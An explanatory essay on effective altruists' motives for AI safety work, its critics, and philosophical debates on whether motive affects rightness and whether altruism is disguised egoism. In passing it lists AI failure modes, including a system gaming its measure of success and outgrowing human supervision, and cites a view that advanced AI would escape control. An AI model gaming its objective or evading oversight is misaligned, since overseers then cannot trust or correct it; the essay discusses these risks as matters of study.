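# Effective-altruist motives for work on AI: the critics, the defences, and whether motive matters

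## What is effective altruism, and why do its members work on AI?

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reason to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and then acting on them. The name also refers to the movement of people who do this, which took shape in Oxford between 2009 and 2011. For years, those who had heard of the movement knew it for malaria nets and for young people who gave away a tenth of their pay, but it is now better known for its members' fear of artificial intelligence (AI).

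Many effective altruists think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and some have built their careers around preventing one. They say they do this to help others, but many people doubt it, and some critics suspect self-interest. Other critics worry most about the members who are sincere. The Trump administration attacked the movement by name in September 2026, as Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). The dispute often starts from a mistaken idea of what effective altruists have agreed to, which is less than the name suggests.

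### What an effective altruist signs up to

The most careful definition comes from William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) describes an intellectual project, which uses evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good with "a given unit of resources", and a practical project, which uses those findings to try to improve the world. He takes "the good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally, but treats this as a working assumption.

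MacAskill's definition refers to a unit of resources, so it covers making the same gift go further but not giving more. Someone who gives away one per cent of their income, and chooses the charity with great care, is practising effective altruism with that one per cent. The definition requires no sacrifice, and this was deliberate. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent opposed putting any sacrifice into the definition and 12.5 per cent favoured it. Ordinary members disagree about whether they are under an obligation. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 members, 56.5 per cent saw effective altruism as more a duty or obligation, and 37.7 per cent saw it as more an opportunity. *Altruism isn't about sacrifice*, a post on the movement's online forum, describes one member's search for the activities that help the most with the least personal sacrifice.

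The definition also does not specify a motive, which is what moves a person to act, such as love, duty, fear or greed. The project does require an intention, which is what the person aims to bring about. Pummer and MacAskill (2019) hold in their encyclopedia entry, *Effective Altruism*, that someone who is genuinely trying to do the most good is engaged in the project, even if the attempt fails. They do not specify why the person must be trying, so the motive could be pity, guilt or a wish to impress one's friends, provided the person is genuinely trying.

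Altruism ordinarily means wanting another person's good for its own sake, which is a motive, but MacAskill's definition of effective altruism doesn't require one. A critic who proves that an effective altruist works for applause has shown that this person is not an altruist, but the person may still be doing effective altruism by that definition. MacAskill wanted a concept that people with very different moral views could use, and this breadth left the definition somewhat thin. *Clarifying the core of Effective Altruism*, another forum post from within the movement, calls it odd to define the project without any claim about what people morally should do, when in practice a shared belief in the importance of morality distinguishes its members. That seems right as a description of the members.

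Critics also tend to equate effective altruism with utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing, counting everyone equally. The confusion is understandable, since 52.8 per cent of respondents to the 2017 survey said they leaned towards utilitarianism. But a utilitarian must give up their own interests whenever others would gain more, and may in principle use any means that lead to the best total. MacAskill requires neither. Pummer and MacAskill define effective altruism as trying to do the most good "without violating constraints", such as those against lying and stealing. *Acting on Utilitarianism*, a guide to living by the theory, distinguishes the two on the same grounds. The fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who was once the movement's best-known donor, gave people reason to ask whether members always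 respect these constraints.

### From a pond to artificial intelligence

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Anyone would wade in, even if it ruined a pair of shoes. Singer retold the story in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (October 2026) and drew the same moral, that people in rich countries constantly pass up chances to save lives in poor countries through cheap measures such as bednets.

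In 2009 MacAskill and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to the most effective charities. Nolan and Forlini, in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026), describe the idea as treating charity like a maths problem. Pummer and MacAskill cite an estimate of about $3,500 to prevent one death from malaria with bednets, against the $9.5 million that the US government typically spends to save a life. When costs differ by a factor of more than two thousand, where people give can easily matter more than how much they give.

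If that holds for money, it ought to hold for working hours. The founders set up a second organisation, 80,000 Hours, to advise people on choosing a career that does good. At first it promoted "earning to give", which means taking a lucrative job in order to donate much of the salary. It later admitted to having pushed this too hard, and came to recommend it for only about 15 per cent of altruistic graduates who could be happy in many careers. It advised the rest to work on the problems directly. That shift makes it much harder for outsiders to tell altruism from ambition, because a donor visibly gives up money, while someone who does good through a job may gain a salary, colleagues and a reputation.

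Effective altruists then turned to the risk of extinction. Pummer and MacAskill present the argument for this as an objection they have to answer. Earth alone could host around 10<sup>16</sup> people (ten million billion) over the next billion years. If their lives would go well, and if bringing about good lives counts as doing good, then lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion is worth ten million lives in expectation (the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability). That is ten thousand times as much as a project that will almost certainly save a thousand people today. Reasoning of this kind leads to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority.

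To accept Singer's pond argument, one has only to agree that distance makes no moral difference, but to accept the extinction argument, one must also agree that people who may never exist count, that a tiny chance of a vast benefit can outweigh a near-certain smaller one, and that somebody can tell which actions lower the risk. Pummer and MacAskill accept that reasonable people disagree about how to handle such probabilities and how to weigh future people, and they deny that effective altruism depends on the answers. Many members reject at least one of the extra claims.

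AI entered the argument as one of several possible causes of extinction, an idea that came from writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. As Roytburg and Miller recount in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Bostrom held that the possible outcomes of a machine far cleverer than people are so extreme, for good or ill, that research on controlling it has to come first. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic and held that any such machine built by current methods would escape control and end humanity. Effective altruists judge a cause by a standard set of questions, which Abi Olvera, a member of the movement, lists in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026): how many people it helps, whether anyone else is already working on it, and whether the work succeeds when someone checks. Ten years ago AI did very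 well on the second question, since hardly anyone was working on it. By Olvera's account the field is now large and well funded, so a newcomer needs a better reason than neglect to work on it.

The case for working on AI doesn't have to depend on the far future, either. If an AI catastrophe could happen within a few decades, the eight billion people now alive are reason enough to try to prevent it. Cutting their risk of dying in one by one in a million would save eight thousand lives in expectation. The argument then depends largely on how likely the catastrophe is and whether anyone's work really changes the odds.

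### The work, the money and the people

AI safety work is research, policy or company work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Much of the technical work stems from a list of problems that Roytburg and Miller summarise. An AI system may cause harmful side effects while carrying out its task, game the measure of success instead of doing the job, cause accidents while trying things out, or fail in conditions unlike those in its training. People may also be unable to supervise it once its work is too complex for them to check.

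People do this work in three kinds of place:

- **Independent research.** Universities and non-profit groups study how AI models work and when they break, and keep records of AI failures.
- **Policy and advocacy.** Think tanks, campaigners and advisers to governments work on such things as rules for AI developers and controls on the export of computer chips.
- **Jobs inside AI companies.** Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test the companies' own models and try to make them safer.

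Jobs at AI companies cause the most difficulty, because the people in them are trying to restrain the product their wages depend on. Nolan and Forlini report that effective altruists joined these companies because they believed in AI's promise as well as its danger, so some of them may be there to build AI. Making models more capable is not safety work just because the person doing it is worried about AI.

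AI safety is also more than a branch of effective altruism. Olvera says that many newcomers join because they care about AI and have no attachment to effective altruism, and that AI safety is becoming a movement of its own. Roytburg and Miller examined papers from twelve big AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 9,634 authors whose relevant papers were all about safety. Only 1,233 had written more than one such paper. The count relies on keywords and a language model's judgement, and it omits work that never reached a conference, but it suggests that the field has a small core of regular contributors and many occasional ones.

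The early money came largely from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. They had pledged to give away most of their fortune, according to Amia Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a review of a book by MacAskill in the London Review of Books. Their foundation worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to create Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2017 it spent 42 per cent of its grant money on global health and development and 15 per cent on risks from AI. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health still "gets much more money than AI", even though AI gets the most emphasis. The movement has ties to AI companies through people as well as grants. Scribner notes that *Time* magazine found deep links to the movement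 among Anthropic's early staff and funders, though neither Dario Amodei, its chief executive, nor Daniela Amodei, its president, has identified as an effective altruist.

Effective altruism has no membership list, so the best picture of its members comes from a voluntary survey. Nolan and Forlini report that in the 2024 round, 68.8 per cent of respondents were men, 75 per cent were white and about 70 per cent leaned left. Their average age was 32.4. Members' priorities have changed a lot since 2017, when 41 per cent named extreme poverty as the top cause and 16 per cent named AI. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that in 2024 about 70 per cent of roughly 1,850 respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about as many rated global health and poverty that highly. Respondents thought the movement should give 35 per cent of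 its resources to longtermist causes, 36.6 per cent to helping people in the near term and 24.3 per cent to animals.

Respondents' level of involvement in effective altruism was by far the best predictor of their priorities. The most engaged members rated AI higher, while the less engaged leaned towards poverty and climate change. This may be because people who think hardest about the question end up prioritising AI, but it could equally be because people who spend their time with other effective altruists adopt their views. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

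### Three questions about one motive

Jacob Davis and Williams both attacked the movement in November 2026, but on different grounds. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Davis charges that people who talk of helping distant strangers increasingly send the money to one another, which casts doubt on whether their altruism is real. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, objects to the movement's closeness to AI companies and its openness to letting AI inherit the future. The closeness raises the worry that the work may not do any good. The complaint about letting AI inherit the future is that it is a bad thing to want, even if the people who want it are sincere.

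So it pays to ask separately:

1. Is the altruistic motive real?
2. Is it a good motive?
3. Does it bear on whether the work is justified?

Psychological egoists would answer no to the first question, since they claim that everyone, including nurses and firefighters, ultimately acts only for their own good. The last question is about moral justification, meaning the reasons that make an action right or permissible, whether or not the person acted on them.

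A doctor who studies childhood leukaemia might leave her hospital to join an AI laboratory's safety team at three times the pay, telling her colleagues that she will help more people this way. If she means it, and would have gone for half her old salary, her altruism is real. Whether it is good depends on what it consists of. She may care deeply about the patients she is leaving and think that far more people are at risk elsewhere. Or she may have come to see each patient as counting for very little in a vast total, and have no objection to happier machines replacing humanity. She wants the good of others in either case, but many people who would admire her for the first motive would be disturbed by the second.

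Whether she should have gone depends on the difference her move makes at the laboratory and the hospital, or, in Pummer and MacAskill's terms, on what "wouldn't have happened otherwise". Neither portrait settles this. Her tests may catch dangerous faults that everyone else would have missed, but they may also mostly reassure customers and help the company sell a risky product sooner. The next applicant might have done the job just as well, while the leukaemia study closes because there is no one to run it.

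A colleague from the same ward might take the same job for the money, and find a flaw that would have let the model help someone make a weapon. The colleague's motive isn't altruistic and there isn't much in it to admire, but it would be hard to call the work unjustified. A third doctor might join because she wants her own children to live to adulthood. Few people would think that a bad motive, even though it isn't impartial.

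The pay still matters in one way, because a doctor earning three times her old salary has a financial incentive to believe that the safety team's tests are good, and outsiders cannot easily check whether they are.

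## Does a person's motive affect whether an action is right?

People often say that someone did the right thing for the wrong reason, which suggests that an action can be right despite a bad motive. But some people would also say that it is wrong to turn in a fugitive out of revenge and right to do it out of public spirit. Sverdlik, in *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, takes this as a sign that common-sense views conflict on whether motive affects rightness.

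In a hypothetical case, three companies sell hospitals software for calculating drug doses, and all three programs have a flaw that in rare cases makes them calculate an adult's dose for a small child. At the first company, Nadia finds the flaw and fixes it because she will get a bonus. At the second, Tomas fixes it because he can't bear that it might poison children he will never meet. At the third, Ruth finds the flaw and hides it because the friend who wrote the code would lose his job. Nadia and Tomas make identical repairs, which protect patients equally well. Most people would think better of Tomas than of Nadia, but it is less obvious that his action was better.

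### Good and bad motives

The English legal reformer Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), argued that no kind of motive is bad in itself. He defined a motive as a pleasure or pain that moves a person to act. Because he held that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, he concluded that motives are good or bad only through their effects. This inference is weaker than he supposed, since some of his motives are themselves pains, such as the uneasiness that drives a man out of a burning house. The rest of his case doesn't depend on it. He goes through the motives one by one and gives examples in which the same motive leads to harmless or admirable actions and to terrible ones.

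Suppose one man kills for pay and another ploughs a field for pay. People call the killer's motive lucre and the ploughman's motive industry, but both men want money. Bentham thought that words like "avarice" and "lust" already imply disapproval, because people properly use them only when the results are bad. Calling avarice a bad motive is therefore true but uninformative. Nadia wants money too, and whether her colleagues call her greedy or hard-working may depend on what they think of her repair.

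Bentham treats kindness in the same way. The good-will that leads someone to feed a starving man can also lead that person to help an arsonist escape from prison, or to lie under oath at the arsonist's trial. Ruth's loyalty is good-will of this kind. She thinks about her friend's troubles and not about the children, who are more numerous but far away. Bentham thought the law was right to punish a man as heavily for a cruelty he commits for his son's sake as for one he commits for his own.

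Bentham still ranked motives. He put good-will first because the actions it prompts are the most likely to serve the general happiness. It also works as strongly in secret as in public, whereas people motivated by love of reputation behave well only to the extent that others are likely to find out. He could therefore prefer Tomas's motive to Nadia's as a general rule while thinking their repairs equally good.

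Bentham also noticed how people use motives in a quarrel. When a rich man gives a large sum to charity to win public favour, his enemies call his motive ostentation and his friends call it public spirit. In *A Table of the Springs of Action* (1817), Bentham added that each party in politics attributes good motives to itself and bad ones to its opponents, whatever either side does. Readers of the dispute over effective altruism should probably keep this in mind.

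In *Motive Utilitarianism* (1976), the philosopher Robert Adams pointed out that Bentham's results depend on describing motives in very little detail. "Wanting money" covers both the killer and the ploughman, but "wanting money enough to kill a stranger for it" covers only the killer, and it is much harder to think of a good side to that motive. Adams also observed that a general's bloodthirstiness may sometimes, even predictably, do more good than a kinder motive would, and that we still want to call it the worse motive.

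### Motive and intention

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known statement of the view that "the motive has nothing to do with the morality of the action" in *Utilitarianism* (1861). On his view, someone who saves a drowning person does what is right, whether out of duty or in the hope of a reward. Someone who betrays a friend's trust does wrong, even if the aim is to help another friend to whom they owe more. But Mill thought the motive had much to do with the worth of the person acting. By this standard, Nadia and Tomas both acted rightly, though Tomas may well be the better person. Ruth acted wrongly, however much she owed her friend.

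Mill did not fully explain why motives are irrelevant. Sverdlik tentatively suggests that Mill was relying on the utilitarian view that actions should be judged by their consequences. A motive comes before the action, so it can't be one of its consequences. Earlier utilitarians had also insisted that people need not be motivated by the standard used to judge their actions. The jurist John Austin wrote in 1832 that no sound utilitarian ever thought a lover should kiss his mistress "with an eye to the common weal". The kiss adds to the general happiness without the lover having to think about it.

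A clergyman, J. Llewellyn Davies, objected to Mill with the case of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant saves the man from drowning in order to torture him, and it seems absurd to call that a right action. In a footnote to a later edition, Mill answered that Davies had confused motive with intention. The intention is what a person wills to do, and the motive is the feeling that makes them will it. The tyrant's intention differs from an ordinary rescuer's, because pulling the man out is "only the necessary first step" of an act far worse than letting him drown. Mill held that the morality of an act depends entirely on the intention, and that the motive matters morally only if it changes the act.

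In *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, Gibbard imagines a different tyrant, who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the good publicity. He does nothing further to the man, who goes free. This tyrant has a bad motive for doing what he ought to do. Nadia resembles him, though her case is much milder. She would have been more like Davies's tyrant if she had repaired the flaw so that hospitals would trust the software with patients' records that she meant to steal.

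Mill's footnote raises a problem if the tyrant dies on the beach before he can hurt anyone. The rescue has then turned out well, so someone who judges by results would have to call it right, while Mill, judging by intention, would call it atrocious. Bentham's solution was to judge an intention by the consequences the person expected. That gives a sensible verdict on the tyrant, but it makes the morality of the act depend on what he expected as well as on what happens.

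Ruth's intention is also harder to identify than it seems. She wants her friend to keep his job and foresees that a child may die as a result, but she doesn't want any child to come to harm. Catholic moralists developed the doctrine of double effect for cases with both a good and a bad effect. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, lists its traditional conditions: the act must not be bad in itself, the person must not directly intend the bad effect, the bad effect must not be a direct cause of the good one, and the good must be in proportion to the bad. Ruth's act fails at least the last condition, because one man's job can't outweigh children's lives.

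The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubts that the distinction between intended and foreseen harm usually determines whether an act is permissible. In Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, a pair of papers, Scanlon imagines a military commander who asks the prime minister to approve a raid. The bombs would destroy a munitions plant and kill some civilians, and the deaths would probably also weaken public support for the war. It would be strange for the prime minister to reply that the raid's permissibility depends on which of these results the commander intends. The prime minister needs to know whether the military gain justifies the deaths, which doesn't depend on the commander's state of mind.

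### Credit for doing the right thing

Moral worth is the credit a person deserves for an action. Immanuel Kant's account of it in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) is much stricter than most people's would be. He thought that only a good will is good without qualification, since intelligence or courage makes matters worse when it serves a bad will. In his view, a morally good action must conform to the moral law, and the person must do it for the sake of that law.

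Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even children, the same price because honesty is good for business. Kant thinks the shopkeeper does what duty requires but deserves no moral credit for it. By the same reasoning, Nadia was right to make her repair but deserves no moral credit.

Few readers object to Kant's verdict on the shopkeeper. But Kant then describes people so sympathetic by nature that they take pleasure in spreading happiness, with no thought of vanity or gain. In his view, their kindness deserves praise and encouragement, but it has no true moral worth either and does not deserve esteem. Tomas, who seemed to be the hero of the example, would not deserve esteem either if only his feelings moved him.

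Kant's reason is that a feeling leads to right action only by luck. Tomas happened to feel sympathy for the children, while Ruth felt equally warm sympathy for her friend. Neither feeling included any check on whether the action it prompted was right. A sense of duty does include one, because a person who acts from duty is moved by the thought that the action is required.

To illustrate this, Kant imagines that grief has numbed the kindly man to other people's troubles. The man helps anyway, because he ought to, and Kant says that now, for the first time, his action has genuine moral worth. Kant removes the man's sympathy to see whether anything else would move him, not because he recommends misery.

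Others have thought that this gets kindness wrong. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, said that benefits given without affection have "something harsh and dry" about them. Bernard Williams imagined a man who can rescue either his wife or a stranger, and who reasons that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save her. Williams said this man has "one thought too many". These objections are strong when the two people know each other, but weaker for the engineers, since a sick child's parents would hardly care whether a programmer they never met acted from sympathy or duty.

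A more recent theory addresses Kant's worry about luck without requiring a sense of duty. *From duty for the right reasons* explains that philosophers on both sides agree that a right action has moral worth when the motive makes it no accident that the action is right. On the "Right Reasons View", which Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits have defended in different versions, people deserve credit roughly to the extent that they act for the reasons that make the action right. *The Goals of Moral Worth* calls such accounts "matching explanations" because the person's reasons must match those that justify the act.

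Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he ought to turn Jim in. Kant could not credit Huck with acting from duty, since Huck thinks he is violating his duty. Arpaly credits Huck because he responds to Jim's humanity, which makes helping Jim right.

Tomas passes the same test, because the software could kill children, and that fact both makes the repair right and moves him. Nadia fails it, because her bonus isn't what makes the repair right. Ruth did the wrong thing, so we can't credit her with a right action, though we may blame her less than someone who hid the flaw for money. A Kantian could still object that Tomas's sympathy may mislead him in future. Defenders of the Right Reasons View can accept this, because they are assessing what moved him in this case.

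### Actions as expressions of character

Virtue ethics, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, starts from what a good person is like. An action expresses character, so we can ask whether it was honest, just, generous or cruel. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), which helped revive this tradition, Anscombe wanted philosophers to give up the terms "morally right" and "morally wrong" if they could, because she thought they were left over from an earlier conception of ethics. Ruth's action was dishonest and unjust to the patients, and on this approach that may be all we need to know. Loyalty is usually a virtue, but a loyal person who is also honest would have reported the flaw and then tried to help her friend.

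Virtue ethicists who still speak of right action disagree about motive. Rosalind Hursthouse defines the right action, roughly, as what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. A virtuous engineer would repair the flaw, so by this definition Nadia did the right thing, even if she didn't do it in the way a virtuous person would. Michael Slote ties rightness more closely to the motive the action actually expresses. According to Pendergraft's review of Sverdlik's book *Motive and Rightness*, Sverdlik holds that Hursthouse's theory appears to leave motives with no effect on rightness, while Slote's gives them an effect but makes it hard to keep right and wrong largely objective.

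The trouble with letting motive decide is that if Nadia's greed made the repair wrong, she would apparently have to leave the flaw alone until someone with better motives came along. Scanlon and Dancy discuss a similar case from the philosopher Judith Thomson. A dying patient in great pain wants the only drug that will relieve it, which will also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and relishes the thought of his death. That is a serious fault in the doctor, but if giving the drug is permissible at all, it would be absurd to make the patient wait for a colleague with better intentions.

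### When a good motive leads to a wrong act

Adams asked what would happen if utilitarians judged motives directly, as they judge acts. He defines motive utilitarianism as the view that one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it has more utility. He showed that the most useful motives can differ from the motives that produce the most useful acts.

His example is Jack, an art lover on his first visit to the cathedral at Chartres. Jack means to stay for the morning but stays all day, although he will miss his dinner and have to drive for hours in the dark, which he hates. Late in the visit he is looking at some carvings on the choir screen that he doesn't much enjoy and won't remember well. Act utilitarianism requires the most useful act every time, so by that standard he ought to leave. But if he had cared more about maximising utility than about seeing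 everything, he would probably have enjoyed the whole cathedral less. That pleasure comes from his enthusiasm, not from looking at the choir screen, so it doesn't justify the time he spends there. Jack therefore has the best motive but acts wrongly because of it.

A utilitarian might answer that people should cultivate the most useful motives, which would reduce Adams's theory to advice about acts. Adams replies with two more characters. Martha has spent her life trying, and failing, to care about particular things more than about the total good. Mary has always cared about them, so her motives have been more useful. Martha has made the best choices open to her, but by the standard of motive utilitarianism she has lived less well than Mary.

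The wrong in Jack's case is trivial, but Adams also wondered whether the best motives might sometimes leave a person unable to sacrifice a friend's happiness for an important duty. He said he didn't know. Ruth could be such a person. If people who stand by their friends do more good over a lifetime than people who don't, her loyalty may be the best motive for her to have, even though it has put children in danger. In such a conflict, Adams thought, a person would have good reason to feel guilty for failing in the duty, and also good reason to be ashamed of the motives needed to fulfil it.

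Adams was not inclined to believe any purely utilitarian theory of motives, but he thought usefulness had to carry some weight. His distinction also matters for effective altruism, because even if the right action is the one that does the most good, it doesn't follow that people should always be thinking about doing the most good.

### When a motive changes the act

So far we have assumed that Nadia and Tomas made the same repair. In practice, people's motives tend to affect what they do. Sverdlik points out that a person acting from a motive keeps checking whether they are getting what they want and adjusts what they do. Someone who kills for revenge may leave the victim's wallet behind, while someone who kills out of greed will take it. If Nadia's bonus depends on a test, she may stop once the software passes, while Tomas may go on to check whether it also gets the doses wrong for elderly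 patients. They would then have done different things, and even Mill could say that Tomas did better.

People also react to the motives they see in others. Sverdlik imagines two teenage girls who are due to visit their grandmother. One enjoys playing cards with her. The other finds the visits tedious and goes only out of duty, and although she tries to hide this, her grandmother can tell. Sverdlik gives each outcome a number of units of happiness, adding the girl's to the grandmother's:

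| | She visits | She stays away |
|---|---|---|
| The girl who enjoys cards | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| The girl who goes out of duty | −5 − 5 = −10 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

On these figures, the first girl ought to visit and the second ought to stay away. Their motives make the same kind of act right for one and wrong for the other. Sverdlik thinks such cases are rare and mostly involve personal relations. He agrees with Mill that saving a drowning person is right whatever the rescuer's motive.

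In Sverdlik's example, the motive matters only because the grandmother notices it, so his theory has difficulty with hidden contempt. He argues in his book that a racist motive can make it wrong to refuse to shake someone's hand when the refusal would otherwise be harmless. But Pendergraft notes that, on Sverdlik's theory, the motive can't make the refusal wrong if it is hidden so well that it doesn't affect how anyone acts or feels. Many people would think the racist still wrongs the other person.

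Scanlon's 2008 book *Moral Dimensions* handles most such cases by separating an act's permissibility from its meaning, which is the significance, for the person acting and for others, of that person's willingness to act for that reason. In Lillehammer's illustration, a Mafioso who rarely pays for his meals pays for one because he feels like showing off. His act is permissible, but it shows his host no respect. Scanlon argues that we can ask whether something is permissible only where there is a choice, and that people can't choose what to see as a reason. Nadia can decide whether to repair the flaw, but she can't simply decide to be moved by the children.

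Lillehammer doubts that the two can always be separated, and gives the example of deliberate humiliation. Suppose that Nadia, having fixed the flaw, describes it in front of the whole office purely to humiliate the colleague who wrote it. Everything she says is true and would have come out eventually. Scanlon could say that she is taking advantage of someone vulnerable, which is wrong for reasons that don't depend on her aim. Lillehammer thinks this misses the point, because without the aim to humiliate it would have been a different kind of act. He seems to be right about that. But her repair is still permissible, since it was the announcement that was cruel.

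Scanlon does accept that motives can affect permissibility where deception is involved. His example is a man who pretends to care about a rich relative's health to benefit from the will. Looking after a sick relative is normally fine, but here the relative is generous only because he believes the concern is real. The man violates a more basic duty not to mislead people about one's reasons or exploit their mistaken beliefs about them. If Nadia falsely told a hospital that she worked only for the children, and it gave her access to its records because of this, she would wrong the hospital even if her repair was flawless. An effective altruist who won a donor's money by faking concern for humanity would likewise wrong the donor, however well the money was then spent.

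## Is altruism self-interest in disguise?

Psychological egoists claim that everyone ultimately acts for their own good, whether or not they realise it. They include people who sincerely want to help, not just those who knowingly fake concern for humanity to win over a donor. If they are right, no effective altruist is an altruist, but neither is anyone else, including someone who wades into a pond to save a drowning child.

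Few major philosophers have held this view openly and most have rejected it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, but it remains a background assumption in psychology and economics. Many people also assume it when they hear that somebody has taken a well-paid job to save the world.

### The case for egoism

Egoists accept that people help one another, often at some sacrifice to themselves. They disagree with defenders of altruism about people's ultimate desires. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, someone wants to go to Main Street because they want an espresso and believe the best one is there. The desire to go there is instrumental, because the person has it only for the sake of the coffee. An ultimate desire doesn't depend on another desire. Defenders of altruism think that some people,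 some of the time, have an ultimate desire for someone else's wellbeing. Egoists think that every desire to help is instrumental, and that the ultimate desire behind it is always for some benefit to the helper.

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that gifts are self-interested because they are voluntary, and "of all voluntary acts, the object is to every man his own ...". In his earlier *Elements of Law*, he explained charity as pleasure in one's own power, since nothing better proves a man's power to him than being able to fulfil other people's desires as well as his own. Nietzsche later gave a similar account of benevolence. Hobbes didn't count gifts to strangers as charity, because he thought the giver was either buying friendship or, out of fear, buying peace.

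The French nobleman La Rochefoucauld expressed the view that altruism is disguised self-interest when he wrote that "the most disinterested love is, after all, but a kind of bargain". In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), the psychologist Daniel Batson treats this remark as the orthodox Western answer.

Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch doctor who settled in London, pushed the argument further in *The Fable of the Bees*. He saw no merit in saving a baby who is about to fall into a fire, because the rescuer spares himself the pain of watching the baby fall. He also considered the hardest case for an egoist, the person who does good in secret and wants no thanks. Mandeville thought that even this person enjoys contemplating their own worth, and that this enjoyment is a symptom of pride.

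This kind of egoism is hard to refute, because the benefit may be delayed, purely mental, or sought unconsciously. It can even account for soldiers who throw themselves on a grenade to save their comrades. In-Mind's *Altruism* lists what an egoist could suggest: they wanted to escape the guilt of letting others die, hoped for admiration or a reward in heaven, or didn't realise that the grenade would kill them. Everyday life also gives egoism some support, since kind acts often turn out to have had a selfish purpose, and people who want others to behave well usually offer rewards or threaten punishments.

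### Butler's reply

The reply that persuaded most philosophers came from an Anglican clergyman, Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). He began by separating self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from desires for particular things, such as food, reputation, revenge or a neighbour's good.

Self-love can't make anyone happy by itself, because happiness comes from getting the particular things one desires. Butler pointed out that eating food is pleasant and swallowing a stone is not, because people have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure therefore depends on an appetite for the food itself. In a modern version of the argument, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism, someone who gets happiness from playing hockey wouldn't get it unless they wanted to play hockey for its own sake.

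Suppose a woman nurses her neighbour through an illness and is delighted when he recovers. An egoist says that she did it for the delight. But his recovery wouldn't have delighted her if she hadn't wanted him to get better, so her delight depends on the desire that the egoist was trying to explain away. Mandeville's rescuer is in the same position, since watching a baby fall into the fire would hurt only someone who already cared what happened to the baby.

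Butler's argument isn't conclusive, because some pleasures need no earlier desire. Someone can like the smell of a flower they have never smelled before. Similarly, a person might discover by accident that helping feels good, and then help to have the feeling again. So Butler doesn't prove that altruism exists, but he does show that the egoists' most common argument, that kind people enjoy being kind, doesn't prove their case.

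Butler's second argument was that people sometimes ruin themselves for revenge, knowing they will be worse off. This is neither altruism nor self-interest, and if hatred can move people this way, it isn't especially mysterious that love could too. He thought benevolence was exactly as disinterested as ambition or revenge.

### A theory that nothing could contradict

An egoist may answer that the avenger wanted revenge, and so was pleasing himself. Butler anticipated this reply and argued that if an action counts as self-love merely because the desire behind it is the agent's own, then every possible action is self-love. He objected that this usage is "not the language of mankind", and that if it were, we would need new words to distinguish calculating one's advantage from dying for a friend.

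*Egoism vs. Altruism* (Fieser, 2001) credits two modern philosophers with related objections to egoism, the view that people always act from self-interest. It reports that Bernard Gert held that Hobbes's egoism is true only by definition, and that Joel Feinberg held that egoism is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. For example, an egoist can explain whatever a doctor does when she is choosing between her leukaemia patients and a job on an AI laboratory's safety team. If she takes the job, she wanted the salary. If she gives the salary away, she wanted to feel generous. If she stays on the ward at a third of the pay, she wanted to feel loyal. An explanation that fits every choice gives no reason to expect one over another. It also can't be a criticism of her, since it applies equally to the nurse who replaces her and the journalist who exposes her.

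To make a substantive claim, an egoist has to name the benefit the helper is after. Researchers can then remove that benefit and see whether the helping stops. If a student shows interest in something that could improve their grade, and the interest continues once the grades are in, then the grade was not the ultimate goal, as In-Mind explains. Batson and his colleagues spent decades using this method to study kindness.

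### Helping when it is easy to leave

Batson hypothesises that empathy, by which he means feelings such as sympathy and tenderness towards someone in need, produces an ultimate desire to help that person. The most obvious egoist rival is Mandeville's view that people help in order to stop the unpleasant feeling of seeing someone suffer. But leaving is usually an easier way to stop that feeling, so if Mandeville is right, people who feel empathy should help less when they can easily leave.

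Batson and his colleagues published an experiment in 1981 in which 44 students watched another student, Elaine, receive electric shocks at random intervals. The students believed they were watching on closed-circuit television, but it was a recording, and Elaine was working with the researchers. She told an assistant that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The assistant then suggested that the student watching might take her place, and the experimenter asked whether the student would.

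The researchers told some students that if they refused they would have to watch eight more rounds, and told others that they could go. They also showed each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either very like the student's own or very different, because people tend to feel more empathy for those who resemble them. These are the shares who agreed to take the shocks:

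| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seems different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seems similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

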